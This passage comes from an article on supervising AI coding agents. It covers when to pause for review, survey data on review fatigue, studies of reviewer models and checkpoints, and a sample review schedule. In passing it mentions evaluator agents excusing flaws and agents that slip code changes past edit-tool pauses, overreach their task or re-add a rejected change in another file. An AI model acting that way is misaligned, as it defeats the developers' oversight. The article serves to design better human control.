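Reviewing code after an agent writes it also has limits. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 55% of developers found large or multi-file changes hard to review, and 51% had trouble spotting problems in plausible-looking code. More than two thirds agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what agents produce. Half admitted that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

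These are developers' own accounts, and the researchers discarded almost two thirds of the submissions, mostly because people had answered too quickly. But 65% of the remaining respondents had also noticed their code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain. If their accounts are accurate, many of them are approving code that they can see getting worse.

InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) describes an October survey with a similar result. The research firm Coleman Parkes found that coding agents had moved the main bottleneck from writing code to debugging, understanding and maintaining it. The survey's sponsor, Undo, sells tools for finding the causes of bugs, so it benefits from that conclusion.

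Developers who review an agent's code carefully aren't necessarily careful about its other actions. Wu and colleagues report that 61% of developers who closely reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of other developers. That difference could easily be due to chance. A team that reviews every change before merging may therefore still need separate protection for its database.

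### When to pause

The best time for a check depends on how often the agent goes wrong and how much work a late discovery wastes. Suppose a task has six units of 30 minutes each, and the agent has a 90% chance of getting each one right. A check takes 10 minutes and finds any mistake, and the agent then has to redo everything from the mistake onwards. With a check after every three units, the expected rework for each group of three is:

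(0.1 × 3) + (0.9 × 0.1 × 2) + (0.9² × 0.1 × 1) = 0.561 units, or about 17 minutes

The same calculation for other intervals gives these totals:

| Checks | Minutes checking | Expected minutes of rework | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, at the end | 10 | 53 | 63 |
| After every three units | 20 | 34 | 54 |
| After every two units | 30 | 26 | 56 |
| After every unit | 60 | 18 | 78 |

Two or three checks take the least total time here. If the agent got each unit right 99% of the time, a single check at the end would be fastest, at about 16 minutes. The example leaves out mistakes in the rework and the time needed to find the faulty unit. It also treats a minute of the agent's time as equal to a minute of the developer's.

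In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) extended this model to include the time to find a mistake. Their version works backwards from the last step to choose the best moments to pause. They tested it with 48 people supervising a simulated agent that filled shopping carts, edited images or played a cooking game. Planned pauses reduced the average time per task by 13.5% compared with checking only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. The pauses reduced the time by about 29% when the mistake came early, saved almost no time when it came in the middle, and added 4.5% when it came late.

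Every task in that comparison contained a mistake, so pauses would help less with an agent that usually gets things right. The tasks also had clear right answers, whereas a poor design can go unnoticed at a check. It can then get harder to fix with every later feature, which is a reason to check early.

Interruptions also take more of a developer's time than the check itself. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which developers needed 10–15 minutes to recover from an interruption while fixing bugs, and 30–60 minutes during architecture and security work. It therefore makes sense to group small questions.

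Pausing an agent once, at the right time, may work about as well as reviewing it repeatedly. In *PAUSE*, Patel, Tan and colleagues (2026) stopped agents just before their first edit to a project's source code. By then the typical agent had taken 60% of its actions, mostly reading code, reproducing the bug and running tests. A second model read the record so far and wrote a repair plan. This worked about as well as a system that reviewed the agent at regular intervals, and the reviewing model cost only 11–15% as much. Earlier pauses gave the reviewer too little information, and later ones came after the agent had already built on its own changes.

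The reviewer in that experiment was a model rather than a person, and it was often stronger than the agent, so part of the benefit may come from better advice. The tasks were also separate bug fixes. *Before the First Edit?* (2026) notes that agents can change code with ordinary commands as well as with the editing tool. A pause that depends on the editing tool can miss those changes.

A harness can also use a model to check each action before it runs. HiSentinel, a small model described in *Learning When and How to Intervene* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), allows the action, sends the agent back with advice, or pauses for a person when the agent needs information or permission. It raised task completion by up to 14% on a set of 50 bug fixes. Each run lasted at most 30 minutes, so the result is weak evidence about agents that work all day.

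### Frequent review or fewer, better reviews

The case for frequent review is that nothing else reliably catches a bad design or an unwanted feature. Automatic checks miss both, and evaluator agents make excuses for them. Bad code also spreads when it is copied into later code. The study of 182 repositories found that agents' code changed relatively more where teams merged more work without review, which is consistent with this argument but doesn't establish it.

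One objection is that people can't give this the attention it requires. A developer who has approved 50 requests is barely checking the next one, and approving requests without reading them closely gives false confidence. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of its permission requests. People seem to engage more with a decision about the whole task, though they may reject plans simply because they have changed their minds. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) also describes approving a plan instead of each step as a way to reduce fatigue.

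The two positions are partly about different kinds of review, approving commands and reading code. There is strong evidence against asking people to approve every command, but it doesn't show that they should review the code only once a day. After a day of unattended work, the change may be too big for anyone to understand. A reasonable compromise is to let software handle routine permissions and have a person review each unit of work while it is still small enough to read. No experiment has varied how often people review an agent's code and measured the effect on the code's structure, so the right frequency is still a guess.

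### A schedule for a six-hour task

Suppose an agent has six hours to add refunds to the billing program, in four units: recording a refund, correcting invoice totals, emailing the customer and updating the monthly report. A schedule might look like this, with limits that each team would adjust:

| Trigger | Decision for the developer |
|---|---|
| The plan is ready | Does it cover what users need and exclude what they don't? |
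| The agent is about to make its first edit | Is it putting the refund code in the right place and reusing the currency function? |
| A unit is finished and its tests pass | Keep it, return to the last snapshot, or change the plan? |
| A change passes 400 lines | Split it, cut it or accept it? |
| The request is ambiguous, or the work no longer fits the plan | Answer the question, refuse the change or amend the plan? |
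| The same test fails three times, or one unit takes two hours | Try another approach, help the agent or stop? |
| The agent wants to change the live database or email real customers | Is this the right target, and is there a backup the agent can't reach? |
| The run reaches six hours or $100 | Stop at a working snapshot, or set a new limit? |
| The whole task is ready to merge | Merge it, ask for changes or discard it? |

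If nothing unusual happens, the developer makes six planned decisions about the code: on the plan, before the first edit, after each of the first three units, and before merging. The agent also needs separate permission to change the live database or send real emails. The remaining triggers match common complaints, such as agents misunderstanding the request or doing too much. The developer also compares each finished unit with the plan, which catches an agent that builds too little.

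If the developer doesn't answer, the agent should save its work and wait, or move on to a unit that doesn't depend on the answer. The harness should never treat silence as approval. Tools should also distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach, as Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Let the Agent Do It?*, which is based on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 practitioners. Otherwise, if a developer rejects a second currency conversion in one file, the agent might add it to another.

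A team may want to drop a review point after approving everything there for a month. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval can reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference. The team could check for fatigue by occasionally planting a duplicated function in a change and seeing whether the reviewer notices.
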